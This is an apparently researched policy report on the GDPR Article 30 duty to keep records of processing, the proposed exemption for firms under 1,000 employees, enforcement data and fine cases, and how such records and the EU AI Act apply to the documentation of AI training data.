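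The argument is weaker for the lamp shop. The owner already knows that paying 12 people and posting lamps is not high-risk, and does not need an inventory of erasure periods and security measures to work that out. One sentence saying so would probably satisfy an inspector. The shop would also not have to keep updating a record, unless it started doing something riskier, such as tracking its customers' movements.

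But the shop still needs most of those facts to write its privacy notice, answer customers who ask for a copy of their data, and report a breach. The reform leaves these duties unchanged. It removes the obligation to keep the facts together in one document, which is a fairly small part of the work in a shop of 12 people.

*A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia's opinion piece for the IAPP, reaches a similar conclusion about larger firms. Roccia says the change does "barely anything" for the future. Firms must still determine whether their processing is high-risk, carry out impact assessments where necessary and, in many cases, appoint a data protection officer. Roccia expects many to keep at least part of the record because they find it useful. The piece offers no figures, and the IAPP's members keep such records as part of their job, so they may overrate their usefulness. Still, a firm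 that already has a complete record and someone to maintain it has little reason to discard it.

In a joint opinion on 8 July 2025, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the proposal's aim of easing the burden on smaller organisations. They asked for the reasons behind the limit of 750 employees and wanted the law to make clear that public authorities would not benefit. Recital 8 of the final text meets the last request. Their support is consistent with the Supervisor's criticism in 2012 of the duty to document all processing operations. The reform also leaves data protection authorities with records of the processing they worry about most. They can still order any firm to give them information, but if the firm no longer keeps records, they will have to ask it questions instead of requesting a document.

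European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and many other organisations opposed the change in an open letter in May 2025. One of their objections was that a firm's duties should depend on the risk to people, not on the number of employees. The final text partly meets this objection, because firms of any size must still record high-risk processing. But a firm that mistakes a high-risk activity for a low-risk one would now leave it out of the record, whereas under the old rule an inspector would at least have had an entry to question.

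EDRi also feared that reopening the GDPR for a small change would invite bigger ones. The Commission did propose a much wider revision in November 2025, though that plan probably did not depend on Omnibus IV.

The business side can reply that small firms also gain something not measured in hours, because most of those with no record, or an incomplete one, will no longer be breaking the law once the new rule applies. Today such a firm risks a fine even if it treats its customers' data with perfect care. The value of this change depends on how many firms have been ignoring the duty and whether any authority has punished them for it.

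## How complete are the records, and is the duty enforced?

Data protection authorities rarely fine organisations for missing or incomplete records of processing, and most of these fines also cover more serious breaches. It is harder to tell how many firms have a complete record, because most surveys of firms focus on other duties.

### What the fines add up to

Article 83(4) of the GDPR sets the maximum fine for a breach of Article 30 at €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with turnover above €500 million. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, such as processing data without a legal basis.

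The law firm CMS collects published fines in an online database, the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The database held 3,062 fines by 1 March 2026, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026). The 2,685 fines with full details total about €6.11 billion. The average is €2.28 million, but a few very large fines, such as the €1.2 billion that Ireland's authority imposed on Meta in 2023, account for much of the total.

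CMS's reports break fines down by type of violation, not by article. In the *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2025* (2025), three types account for 1,731 of 2,245 fines: insufficient legal basis (669), non-compliance with general principles (644) and insufficient security (418). *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020) shows that the same three subjects led in the GDPR's first years. CMS's database gives each fine only one type, so a failure to keep records can be counted under one of these categories. For example, it classifies a Luxembourg fine based solely on Article 30 as non-compliance with general principles.

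A proper count therefore has to use the articles cited in each decision. Captain Compliance's *GDPR Fine Enforcement Tracker*, a compliance company's online copy of the database, lists them. Of 117 consecutive entries, 109 cite at least one article, and two of those cite Article 30. Both are Czech fines, one of €2,000 from 2019 and one of €400 from 2020, and in both cases the authority also found other breaches.

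If the same share held for the whole database, between 50 and 60 published fines would cite Article 30, but two cases are too few for a firm estimate. The 117 entries are not a random sample, since 48 of them are Czech, and even if they were, the total could be anywhere from fewer than ten to about 200. Still, probably only a small minority of published fines involve the record, and fines that rest on it alone must be rarer.

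The database also omits many cases. In some countries, publishing a decision is a penalty in itself, so authorities do not publish every fine. CMS concludes from random checks and the authorities' own statistics that the real number of cases is probably much higher. The database covers only fines, so it leaves out reprimands and orders. If an inspector finds a gap in a firm's record and gives it a month to fill the gap, the case will not appear.

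### Three cases

On 30 April 2025, Luxembourg's data protection authority fined a company €7,000 for failing to keep complete records. The decision cites only points (a), (c) and (f) of Article 30(1), which cover names and contact details, the categories of people and data, and the time limits for erasure. The company was evidently fined over the time limits even though Article 30 requires them only "where possible". The database doesn't include the company's name or the authority's reason for looking at its records.

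A fine of €7,000 is far below the €10 million ceiling but ordinary for a GDPR fine, ranking 1,563rd of 3,042 by size. The case shows that an authority can punish an incomplete record even if it finds nothing else wrong.

The French case is much larger. On 11 December 2025 the CNIL fined Optimove, an Israeli marketing technology company with 238 employees, €1 million. Optimove had worked as a processor for the music streaming service Deezer, grouping its users by listening habits so that Deezer could target its marketing. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Optimove's employees copied the data of millions of users into a separate, non-production system in April 2019. The contract with Deezer ended in December 2020, but Optimove kept the copy. In late 2022 the data of 46.9 million users leaked, and someone offered the data for sale on the darknet.

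The CNIL found three breaches. Optimove had not deleted the data when the contract ended, had used the data without Deezer's instructions, and had no formal record of processing. Optimove presented its contract with Deezer and an addendum on data processing, which contained some of the information that Article 30(2) requires. But the details of Deezer's data protection officer were missing, and the CNIL did not accept a set of contract papers as a record. The exemption for small firms did not apply because the processing was more than occasional and carried risk.

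The CNIL imposed a single fine for all three breaches, so it is not known how much of it was for the missing record. That share was probably small, because the CNIL based the amount on the leak, the number of people affected, and Optimove's negligence in copying the data and failing to delete them.

A complete record would probably not have prevented the leak. A processor's record does not have to list every copy of the data or the deadline for deleting them. Optimove argued that its employees had made the copy without management's knowledge, in which case management could not have recorded it. But someone who went through the company's systems to write the record might have found the copy.

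A developer under a similar duty for AI could argue that its contracts and technical papers already contain most of what an inspector needs. Optimove made much the same argument and lost, because the GDPR requires a dedicated record. A new law would have to specify whether scattered documents are enough.

On 24 March 2025 Croatia's data protection authority fined a company €40,000 for publishing the personal data of sole traders on its website, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The company's failure to document its processing properly was one of several failings. It had taken the data from public sources and a financial agency, had no valid legal basis for publishing them, and had not informed the people concerned. Its data protection officer was also its managing director, which is a conflict of interest.

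A better record would have done little to protect the sole traders, because the company could have listed "publishing data on sole traders" as a purpose, along with the categories of data, and still had no right to publish the data. The authority nevertheless treated the poor documentation as further evidence that nobody at the company was taking care of data protection.

### How complete are the records?

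To find out what share of firms have complete records, an authority would have to ask a random sample of firms for their records, read them, and publish the results. Fines cannot be used to estimate this share, because authorities do not choose the firms they investigate at random. Surveys can at least reach a broad range of firms.

Two surveys date from the first year or so of the GDPR. GDPR.eu published one as *Millions of small businesses aren’t GDPR compliant, our survey finds* (2019). *Report on the SME experience of the GDPR* (Barnard-Wills, Cochrane and colleagues, 2019) combined the other with interviews for STAR II, a European project to support small firms. More recent figures come from the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. They appear in the *Data Controller Study 2025* (2025), by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, and in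 the government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026).

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Closest subject to Article 30 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barnard-Wills and colleagues | December 2018 to June 2019 | 52 to 60 small firms, most of them Danish or Hungarian | Familiarity with the GDPR | Fairly high, by the firms' own assessment |
| GDPR.eu | 2019 | 716 small businesses in Spain, the UK, France and Ireland | Explaining the processing in plain language, and having a lawful basis for it | About half not completely sure that they complied |
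| ICO | November 2024 to January 2025 | 2,320 organisations | Use of the ICO's guidance on activities such as records and impact assessments | 21% of those that knew of the ICO |
| UK government | October 2025 to January 2026 | 4,450 businesses | Steps taken in the past year to comply with data protection law | 24% of those with personal data introduced new processes; no figure for records |

GDPR.eu's figure, which it presents as half of small businesses "failing" the GDPR, does not measure whether firms keep records of processing. It covers what firms tell people about their processing and whether they have identified a lawful basis, which Article 30 does not require them to record. The respondents were also only "not completely sure" that they complied, and a careful owner whose business fully complies might give the same answer.

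Other respondents were too confident. About two-thirds told GDPR.eu that they used end-to-end encrypted email, but only about 9% of them named such a service when asked which one they used. Others answered "Dropbox" or "Mailchimp", neither of which is an encrypted email service. The ICO's researchers found a similar problem when they interviewed 20 organisations in depth. Several that had reported using technologies such as anonymisation meant something else, or did not use them on personal data. If a survey did ask firms whether they keep a record of processing, a "yes" would therefore be weak evidence unless somebody also looked at the record.

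The ICO's figure of 21% is no better as a measure of compliance. It covers only the 63% of organisations that knew of the ICO, so it is about 13% of the whole sample. Some of these organisations may have wanted help only with impact assessments, and others may have written a good record without reading any guidance.

The ICO did ask about a simpler duty, and the answers are a better clue. British controllers must register with the ICO unless they are exempt. A quarter of the organisations did not know this, and another 7% knew but had not registered. Some of the first group may be exempt, and 72% of the sample were sole traders. But registering takes much less work than writing an inventory of processing, so it would be odd if more firms knew about the inventory and kept it properly than knew about registration and registered.

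The UK government's survey covers only what firms did in the previous 12 months, so a firm that wrote its record in 2018 and has kept it up to date might have nothing to report. Some of the results also changed implausibly fast. The share of firms that had written or updated a privacy notice fell from 18% to 4% in two years, while the share that had sought legal advice rose from 5% to 16%. Firms may have understood the questions differently, though perhaps their habits did change that much.

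The STAR II survey is too small to give reliable percentages, and the researchers warn against using it to quantify anything. Among online respondents, 57% had contacted their data protection authority, compared with one in ten of the firms the researchers interviewed in person. Firms already interested in data protection were evidently more likely to fill in the online form.

The researchers' interviews with 22 business associations are more useful. In *SMEs and the GDPR*, a draft of their report, the associations describe many member firms that knew the GDPR existed but lacked the time or knowledge to follow it. Some firms concentrated on their website's privacy policy without examining what data they processed. These firms can hardly have useful records, since making a record begins with that examination. The draft includes one estimate of 50% non-compliance in a particular industry, but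 this figure is an association's impression and refers to the GDPR as a whole.

Many small firms therefore probably had no adequate record in 2019. The surveys do not show whether the share was a third or nearly all, or whether the situation has improved since.

### Few fines, or few inspections?

A low number of fines over Article 30 could mean that most firms comply or that authorities rarely check. Ten fines from 20,000 inspections would suggest that nearly every firm keeps a proper record, while ten from 12 inspections would suggest that hardly any do. Interpreting the number of fines therefore requires knowing how often authorities ask for records and what they receive.

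Inspections are probably rare. Even if every fine in CMS's database had gone to a different one of the EU's roughly 10 million small and medium-sized firms with employees, only about one in 3,300 would have been fined in nearly eight years, for any breach of the GDPR. At that rate, few firms would be fined over their records even if most kept no records at all.

The numbers are smaller still in the UK. The ICO imposed two fines under the UK's version of the GDPR in the year to March 2025, one on the Police Service of Northern Ireland and one on a software company, according to SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25*. The year before, it fined only four private-sector organisations under data protection law, which the campaign group Open Rights Group criticised in its *Alternative ICO Annual Report* (2024). A British firm without a record is thus very unlikely to be fined for it.

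The way investigations start also makes Article 30 less likely to be enforced. CMS describes complaints from individuals as one of the most important drivers of enforcement. People complain about things they can see, such as a camera in a restaurant or an unwanted newsletter, but a customer cannot see that a shop's record lacks erasure periods and has no particular reason to care. The authorities' joint campaign for 2026 concerns what organisations tell people about their processing, so it is likely to focus more on privacy notices than on internal records.

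Investigations also often start with data leaks. CMS observes that authorities increasingly examine a company's whole approach to data protection after a cyberattack, and they may then discover that it has no record. The CNIL investigated Optimove after a leak that Deezer reported in November 2022. It sent Optimove its first questionnaire in October 2023, almost seven years after the processing began. If Optimove had not lost the data, the CNIL might never have learned that it kept no record.

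An authority that finds a missing record may still choose not to fine the firm. Fines have to be proportionate, and a gap in an internal document seldom harms anyone directly. If the firm has also leaked customer data, the authority may prefer to pursue the leak, which is more serious and easier to explain to a court. If there is no other breach, it can tell the firm to complete the record. Both choices are reasonable, but violations handled in these ways don't appear in statistics on Article 30 fines.

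Some of the associations in the STAR II project said their members believed that only large companies needed to worry about the GDPR, and thought the absence of fines against small firms encouraged this belief. But many of GDPR.eu's respondents gave fear of fines as their main reason for complying, and one said small firms were "easy hits" because they could not afford lawyers. Both reports date from 2019, when the GDPR was new and firms could not yet know how authorities would enforce it.

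### Do the records do any good?

None of the surveys or cases measures whether keeping a record improves data protection, and the existing evidence is mostly opinion. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar organisations with and without a record to see which leaked less data, answered requests faster or deleted more of the data they no longer needed.

In July 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb asked data protection officers and other professionals how much work each part of the GDPR caused them and how much it protected people. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) analyses 510 responses, mostly from people at organisations with at least 500 employees. Respondents said that records of processing took a lot of work. They were divided on whether the records were useful, but somewhat more thought they were than thought they were not.

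Data protection officers have an interest in defending their own work, which may have influenced even this mild approval, but they also criticized parts of that work. They thought impact assessments offered people only limited protection, and 82% of those working at controllers said risk assessments ended in a predetermined outcome. Article 30 leaves less room for this problem because the record is mostly description, although a description does not stop a firm from doing anything.

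In firms with fewer than 250 employees, 43% of the data protection professionals said that they spent more than a fifth of their time on records. Under the original exemption, nearly every working firm of that size had to keep records, so this figure does not support noyb's conclusion that firms use them even if the law does not require them. Small firms that employ a data protection professional are also unusual, and noyb itself found that respondents had exaggerated their working hours.

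When the ICO asked organisations about the effects of data protection law as a whole, 35% agreed that the law had revealed gaps in their security or compliance that they were now addressing, and 34% agreed that it had helped them use and store personal data more efficiently and at a lower cost. The ICO did not report how the gaps were found. It could plausibly have been through an inventory, but also through a leak, a complaint or a training course.

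Some organisations gained little except paperwork. In the ICO's *Data Controller Study* (2024), a charity for people with sight loss said it had already been following the rules before the GDPR, but "now we record that we are doing it rather than naturally doing it". The record may still help an inspector, but it did not change how the charity treated people's data. Organisations that do not know what data they hold have the most to gain, but they are probably also the least likely to write a good record.

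The reform of the exemption would let researchers study the effect of keeping a record, because firms with 900 and 1,100 employees will have different duties for the first time. Researchers could compare such firms before and after the change, for example by how many leaks and complaints they had and how long they took to answer people who asked for their data. Firms below the limit that keep their full record anyway would make any effect harder to detect. Researchers would also have to collect the first figures soon, while firms on both sides of the limit still have to keep a record.

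## What do Article 30 records already say about AI?

Article 30 applies wherever an AI system processes personal data, although it does not mention AI. If the furniture shop ranks job applicants with a program, its record of processing has to cover the ranking, just as it would if a manager read the applications. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) also lists Article 30 among the rules that require developers to document training on personal data. This requirement holds even if the developer wants the finished model to contain no personal data.

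### A developer that trains on web pages

Suppose a company in Lyon with 25 employees scrapes (automatically copies) millions of French and Italian web pages, trains a language model on them, and plans to sell the model to software companies. Its entry might read as follows.

| Field | Entry | What an inspector would still have to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (b) Purpose | Training a language model for sale to software companies | What the buyers will use the model for |
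| (c) People | Authors of public web pages and people named on them | How many people, and how many of them are children |
| (c) Data | Names, jobs, contact details, opinions; some health and political data | Which websites the data came from, and what the company filtered out |
| (d) Recipients | Cloud company | Whether the buyers also receive personal data inside the model |
| (e) Transfers outside the EU | United States | How the cloud company protects the data there |
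| (f) Erasure | Copied pages: one year after training ends | Whether any of the data remain in the model |
| (g) Security | Encrypted storage that only the training team can open | Whether a user could extract the data from the model |

The entry would probably satisfy Article 30, but an inspector would learn little from it about the data. OpenAI's answers to the Italian data protection authority show some of what is missing. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's decision against the company, over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free collection of web text. OpenAI had licensed or produced the rest. It said it had excluded sites with large amounts of personal data and filtered out hate speech, adult content and spam. The authority got these facts by questioning the company,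 and Article 30 would not have required a record of processing to include any of them.

The purpose is also hard to state for a general-purpose model. If a system has one specific use, such as detecting card fraud, the CNIL accepts that this use also defines the purpose of developing it, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. A general-purpose model has no such single use. The EDPB expects a developer to describe at least the type of model, its expected functions and anything already known about its later use, such as whether the developer will sell it or keep it for research. "Training a language model" might therefore be enough to fill in the purpose field of a record but too vague for an authority checking whether the purpose is specific.

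The number of entries the company needs is also unclear. The CNIL treats development and deployment as separate processing, while the EDPB says the stages within each may be one processing activity or several. One developer could describe everything from scraping to the last round of fine-tuning in a single entry, while another could divide the same work into six.

### A clinic with an AI transcription tool

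Suppose a private clinic in Hanover with 30 employees buys a tool that records and transcribes consultations, then drafts a note for the patient's file. The clinic is the controller and the vendor is its processor.

| Field | Entry | What an inspector would still have to ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (b) Purpose | Documenting treatment in patients' files | Whether a person or an AI model writes the first draft |
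| (c) People | Patients, people who accompany them, doctors | How many consultations the tool records |
| (c) Data | Voice recordings, transcripts, notes (health data) | How often the transcripts contain mistakes |
| (d) Recipients | Transcription company | Whose model the company uses |
| (e) Transfers outside the EU | United States (the vendor's subcontractor) | How the subcontractor protects the recordings |
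| (f) Erasure | Recordings: when the doctor approves the note. Notes: ten years after treatment ends | Whether the doctor reads the note before approving it |
| (g) Security | Encrypted transmission, a separate password for each doctor | Whether the vendor keeps copies to train its own model |

Article 30 does not require a clinic to mention AI in its records. The entry could be the same whether the company that types up its patients' notes uses AI or employs typists. An authority therefore could not learn which clinics in its area use AI for patients' notes by collecting their records, unless the clinics had volunteered the information.

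The vendor's record would add little, since the vendor could describe its work for the clinic in one word, "transcription". Neither record has to identify the model or note when the vendor replaces it.

If the vendor uses the recordings to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that use because the purpose is its own. It then needs a legal basis and a separate entry in its own record as a controller. An inspector who compared the two companies' records might notice the discrepancy, but only if the vendor had written that entry. Optimove, which used Deezer's data without instructions, had no record at all.

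### Would a small developer still need a record?

Under the new exemption, firms with fewer than 1,000 employees will mainly have to record high-risk processing. The company in Lyon will probably still need its entry, because Article 35 lists large-scale processing of sensitive data as an example of high risk, and millions of web pages are bound to include some people's illnesses and political opinions. The EDPB also cites a 2023 Court of Justice ruling against Meta. Under that ruling, if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at collection, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

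The authorities' criteria also suggest that scraping data for AI training will often require an impact assessment. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines on impact assessments list nine signs of high risk, and processing that shows two of them usually needs an assessment. Scraping for training will often show four: large scale, sensitive data, new technology and data on vulnerable people. Italy's list of processing that needs an assessment includes the use of AI systems if at least one other sign is present. The CNIL's *AI how-to sheets* are a little more cautious. They say that creating a training dataset can lead to high risks, in which case the assessment is mandatory, so datasets without such risks may not need one.

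A 12-person firm that predicts when lifts need repair, for example, might train its model on sensor readings and maintenance reports signed by technicians. The names are personal data, but the risk to the technicians is small, and the firm could leave the training out of its Article 30 record. It is less clear whether a firm that fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer emails could do the same, because some customers will have mentioned an illness or a debt. Either firm would be wise to write down its reasons for leaving the training out. When a developer claims that its model contains no personal data, the EDPB wants authorities to look for any impact assessment or for the decision that none was necessary.

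The number of employees is a particularly poor guide to an AI developer's reach. OpenAI told the Italian authority that it had fewer than 400 employees in early 2023. In March 2023, ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy, and the authority thought the training data might concern the entire Italian population. OpenAI had a turnover of about $1 billion that year but would have been below the new headcount limit, and only the high-risk condition would have required it to keep a record of its training.

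AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects to the wider exemption partly because of AI. It argues that companies need a clear picture of their own processing to use AI sensibly and securely, and that a record gives them one. It offers no evidence for this, and most developers who scrape the web will have to keep a record anyway. The objection is stronger for ordinary firms that use AI. If someone at the lamp shop starts pasting customers' complaints into a chatbot, the shop will have no customer-service entry to update, so nothing will prompt it to ask where the complaints go. The rest of the GDPR applies regardless of a company's size, as the CNIL's *Regulations on the protection of personal data* reminds developers.

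### Does the finished model contain personal data?

When training ends, the developer can delete the copied pages and then perhaps their entry in the Article 30 record. Whether it may stop documenting the data depends on whether personal data remain in the model. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Italian data protection authority that its model consists of strings of numbers and code and is not a database. It argued that personal data "dematerialise" when the company converts text into the small units that a model processes.

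The national authorities had no common position on whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, so the Irish authority asked the EDPB in September 2024. Three months later, the EDPB answered that only some such models are. A model's parameters may differ from the original data and still retain information about a person that someone can extract. Researchers have extracted such information from some models, and users can do so by accident.

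Some models fail from the outset because they exist to reproduce personal data, such as a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. For any other model to count as anonymous, two things must be very unlikely:

- that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data by asking the model questions, whether on purpose or not.

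Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. A developer cannot rely on a low average if the model readily reveals one person's telephone number. The data protection authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including their cost, the time they take and the technology available. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's own staff can use. Passing a test against known attacks does not show that a model can resist other attacks.

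If the model is anonymous, the company in Lyon must record the scraping and training, but not the storage or sale of the model. It would need a new entry if it ran the model as a service, because users type personal data into their questions.

If the model is not anonymous, then storing, running and selling it all count as processing personal data, and several fields in the record become harder to fill in. The time limit for erasure has to cover the model as well as the copied pages, and the company may want to keep the model for as long as it sells. Every buyer who gets a copy is a recipient, and selling to a buyer in Canada involves a transfer outside the EU. The EDPB does not explain how to fill in these fields, but these consequences follow from treating the model as personal data.

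A company that buys and runs a model that contains personal data becomes responsible for that data. The EDPB wants authorities to consider whether the company checked that the developer had obtained the data lawfully, including where the data came from and whether there had been any ruling against the developer. The developer's Article 30 record may not help with this check, because it need not state the source of the data and the developer need not show it to customers.

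A developer that followed the Austrian advice to delete activities from the record once they have ended could also remove its entry for training too early, while thousands of people were still using the model.

### What authorities tell developers to write down

The EDPB's opinion contains a much longer list than Article 30. If a developer claims that its model is anonymous, authorities should ideally find in its documentation:

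- impact assessments, or the decision that none was needed, and any advice from the data protection officer;
- the measures taken for each source of training data, including the relevant web addresses, and any steps that an outside supplier of data had already taken;
- measures at later stages that removed personal data from the model or checked that none remained;
- the ratio of training data to the model's internal numbers, which bears on how much it may memorise;
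- reports on attempts to extract data, with who made them, when, how and with what result;
- what the developer told the companies that use the model, and the people concerned, about the remaining risks.

This list is advice to authorities, and no single missing item is decisive. It still puts pressure on developers, because an authority that cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures worked may conclude that the developer has breached the accountability principle.

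The CNIL likewise wants developers to analyse and document whether the GDPR applies to their model. According to *CNIL’s Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a developer that no longer needs to identify people does not have to keep their data just in case they ask about it. But it must document its sources well enough for people to exercise their rights. For instance, someone who wants a developer to stop using an old blog needs to be able to find out whether the blog's website was a source.

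If the model retains personal data, the people concerned also have a right to know about it. datenschutz notizen's *The CNIL on AI and data subject information* mentions the purpose, the controller's identity and the recipients, which a developer can copy from its Article 30 record. Article 30 doesn't require the record to include the rest of what the authorities ask for, so the record doesn't show how good the developer's technical file is or whether it tested its model. The CNIL acknowledges in *AI system development* that developers often find the GDPR difficult to apply to training, and offers them a checklist.

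### The documents in the OpenAI case

The Italian data protection authority's decision against OpenAI gives some evidence of which documents an authority uses. The published text, parts of which the authority redacted, never mentions Article 30. In March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority temporarily restricted OpenAI's processing of data on people in Italy, sent two rounds of questions and, in November 2024, fined the company €15 million.

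The authority relied on two other documents to decide whether OpenAI had chosen a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. One was an impact assessment, whose first draft was dated 24 February 2023. The other assessed whether OpenAI's legitimate interests justified the processing. It was undated, and OpenAI produced it only when the authority asked. OpenAI later said it had finished the first draft of this second assessment on 24 February as well, almost three months after the launch.

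Article 30 does not require a record to include the legal basis or the date of an entry, so a complete record would not have helped OpenAI on this point. Some templates include a field for the legal basis, and a dated record made with one of them might have helped.

OpenAI also argued that the GDPR did not apply to it before the launch, because it had no office in the EU and offered nothing there. The authority treated the launch as the date the GDPR began to apply and rejected OpenAI's argument for a later one. On that view, a developer outside Europe can collect its data and train its model before it has to keep a record, and may have to reconstruct the facts afterwards.

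The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. It held that the Italian authority should have handed the case to its Irish counterpart, because the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, while the case was still open. The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI's documents were adequate. Garante Privacy has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

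Several European authorities have also fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition search engine from photographs on the web. Those cases mainly concern the lack of a legal basis and the rights of the people in the photographs. Some authorities may still have read an AI developer's record, since an authority that asks for one and finds it in order has no reason to mention it in a decision. But in the OpenAI case, at least, the authority reached its findings about training without the company's record.

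### The pending changes to the GDPR

The wider revision of the GDPR that the Commission proposed in November 2025 could change which training data Article 30 covers. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use them to identify a person. Developers could then have argued that some of their training data were outside the GDPR, and so outside Article 30. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council's position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data.

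The Council also wants to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards, and to clarify the lawful ground for training on personal data. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its position. Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, has argued that the Commission's original proposals on AI training are likely to cause more problems than they solve.

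Even with a firmer legal basis, developers would still have to keep Article 30 records, because the duty covers lawful processing too. A small developer might use the rule on sensitive data to argue that, with the safeguards in place, a few stray health details no longer make its training high-risk, so it doesn't need to record the training. The size of most training datasets would still weaken that argument.

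### What the duty does not reach

A developer that trains a model only on weather measurements, satellite images of fields or chemical formulas does not need an Article 30 entry for the training, however capable the model is. The record covers web text only because such text nearly always contains personal data. If the company in Lyon copies a novel, the author's name falls under one of the categories in its entry, but the record may not mention the rest of the novel at all.

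The record also has no field for copyright. It need not show whether a publisher sold the company a licence, whether the licence allowed training, or whether a website had asked not to be copied. OpenAI told the Italian authority that website owners can block its crawler, the program that collects pages, but a record would not have to list the sites that did. If a developer removed everything that could identify a person from a newspaper archive, it might no longer have to record using the archive for training, but the copyright questions would remain.

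## What must AI developers document about their training data today?

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data to regulators, to companies that build on the models, and to the public. Developers of high-risk AI systems must keep a separate file, and a California law also requires public summaries. These duties cover all training data, including material such as novels and weather measurements that an Article 30 record can leave out.

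### Files for regulators and customers

Of the AI Act's provisions, Article 53(1)(a) most resembles Article 30 of the GDPR. It requires a provider to write technical documentation for its model, keep it up to date and show it on request to the AI Office (the European Commission's department for the AI Act) or national authorities. *Article 53* also obliges the authorities to keep the documentation confidential.

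At a minimum, Annex XI requires the provider to describe the type and provenance of the training data, how it obtained and selected them, how many data points there were, how it cleaned and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* also lists computing power, training time and energy consumption. A record of processing, by contrast, does not have to show where the data came from or how much there was. The provider may adjust the detail to "the size and risk profile of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*.

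Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider to give companies that want to build a product on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the type and provenance of the training data, but not the number of data points or how the provider looked for biases. The provider may also withhold trade secrets. When the furniture shop buys its program for ranking applicants, this information goes to the company that sells the program, and the shop has no right to it.

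A provider does not have to prepare either file for a model that anyone may freely use, modify and share, if it publishes the model's parameters and describes its architecture and use. Unlike the exemption in Article 30(5) of the GDPR, which depends mainly on the number of employees, this one depends on openness. It does not apply to the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and exempt providers must still publish the public summary.

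A developer can also be exempt from all of these duties if its model took little computing power to train. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of the model's internal numbers times the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. If the 25-person company in Lyon trained a model with 7 billion internal numbers on 10 million web pages of about 1,000 tokens each, the training would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The company would probably not have to publish a summary, but it would still need its Article 30 record.

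### High-risk AI systems

The program that ranks job applicants is a high-risk AI system because the AI Act lists hiring as a sensitive use. Besides logging and registering the system, its provider must follow rules on the data used to train, validate and test it. Article 10 requires the provider to examine where the data came from, how it prepared them, what assumptions it made, whether the data are suitable and whether they are likely to lead to discrimination. If the data are personal, the provider must also consider why they were originally collected.

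The provider has to document this work before it sells the system. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the technical documentation describes the datasets, their provenance, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. Small firms may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, so an investigator could find out how the ranking program was trained even if the provider had replaced it years earlier. Article 30 has no comparable rule on keeping old entries.

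These duties are not yet in force, so there is no evidence yet on how well providers keep these files. Lawmakers postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (高, 2026). National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

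### The public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The AI Office's template for this summary appeared in July 2025 in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It is a six-page form that providers complete mostly with ticks or short descriptions.

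| Part of the template | What the provider must state |
| --- | --- |
| 1. General information | Its name and contact details; the model, its version and any model it is based on; the date it entered the EU market; the kinds, approximate size, content and languages of the data; the latest date of collection |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; a general description of the others |
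| 2.2 Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only that a licence exists and whether it covers text, images, audio or video; for others, the name if publicly known, or else a general description |
| 2.3 Scraped data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour; the months of collection; the types of website; the most important domain names |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it trained on users' conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services |
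| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated data for the training |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of books the provider scanned itself |
| 3. Processing | How it respected website owners' and publishers' refusals, and how it removed illegal content |

The size ranges are wide. For text, the provider ticks one of three boxes: fewer than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two providers could tick the middle box even if one used 10,000 times as much text as the other. The form does not require the provider to state the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

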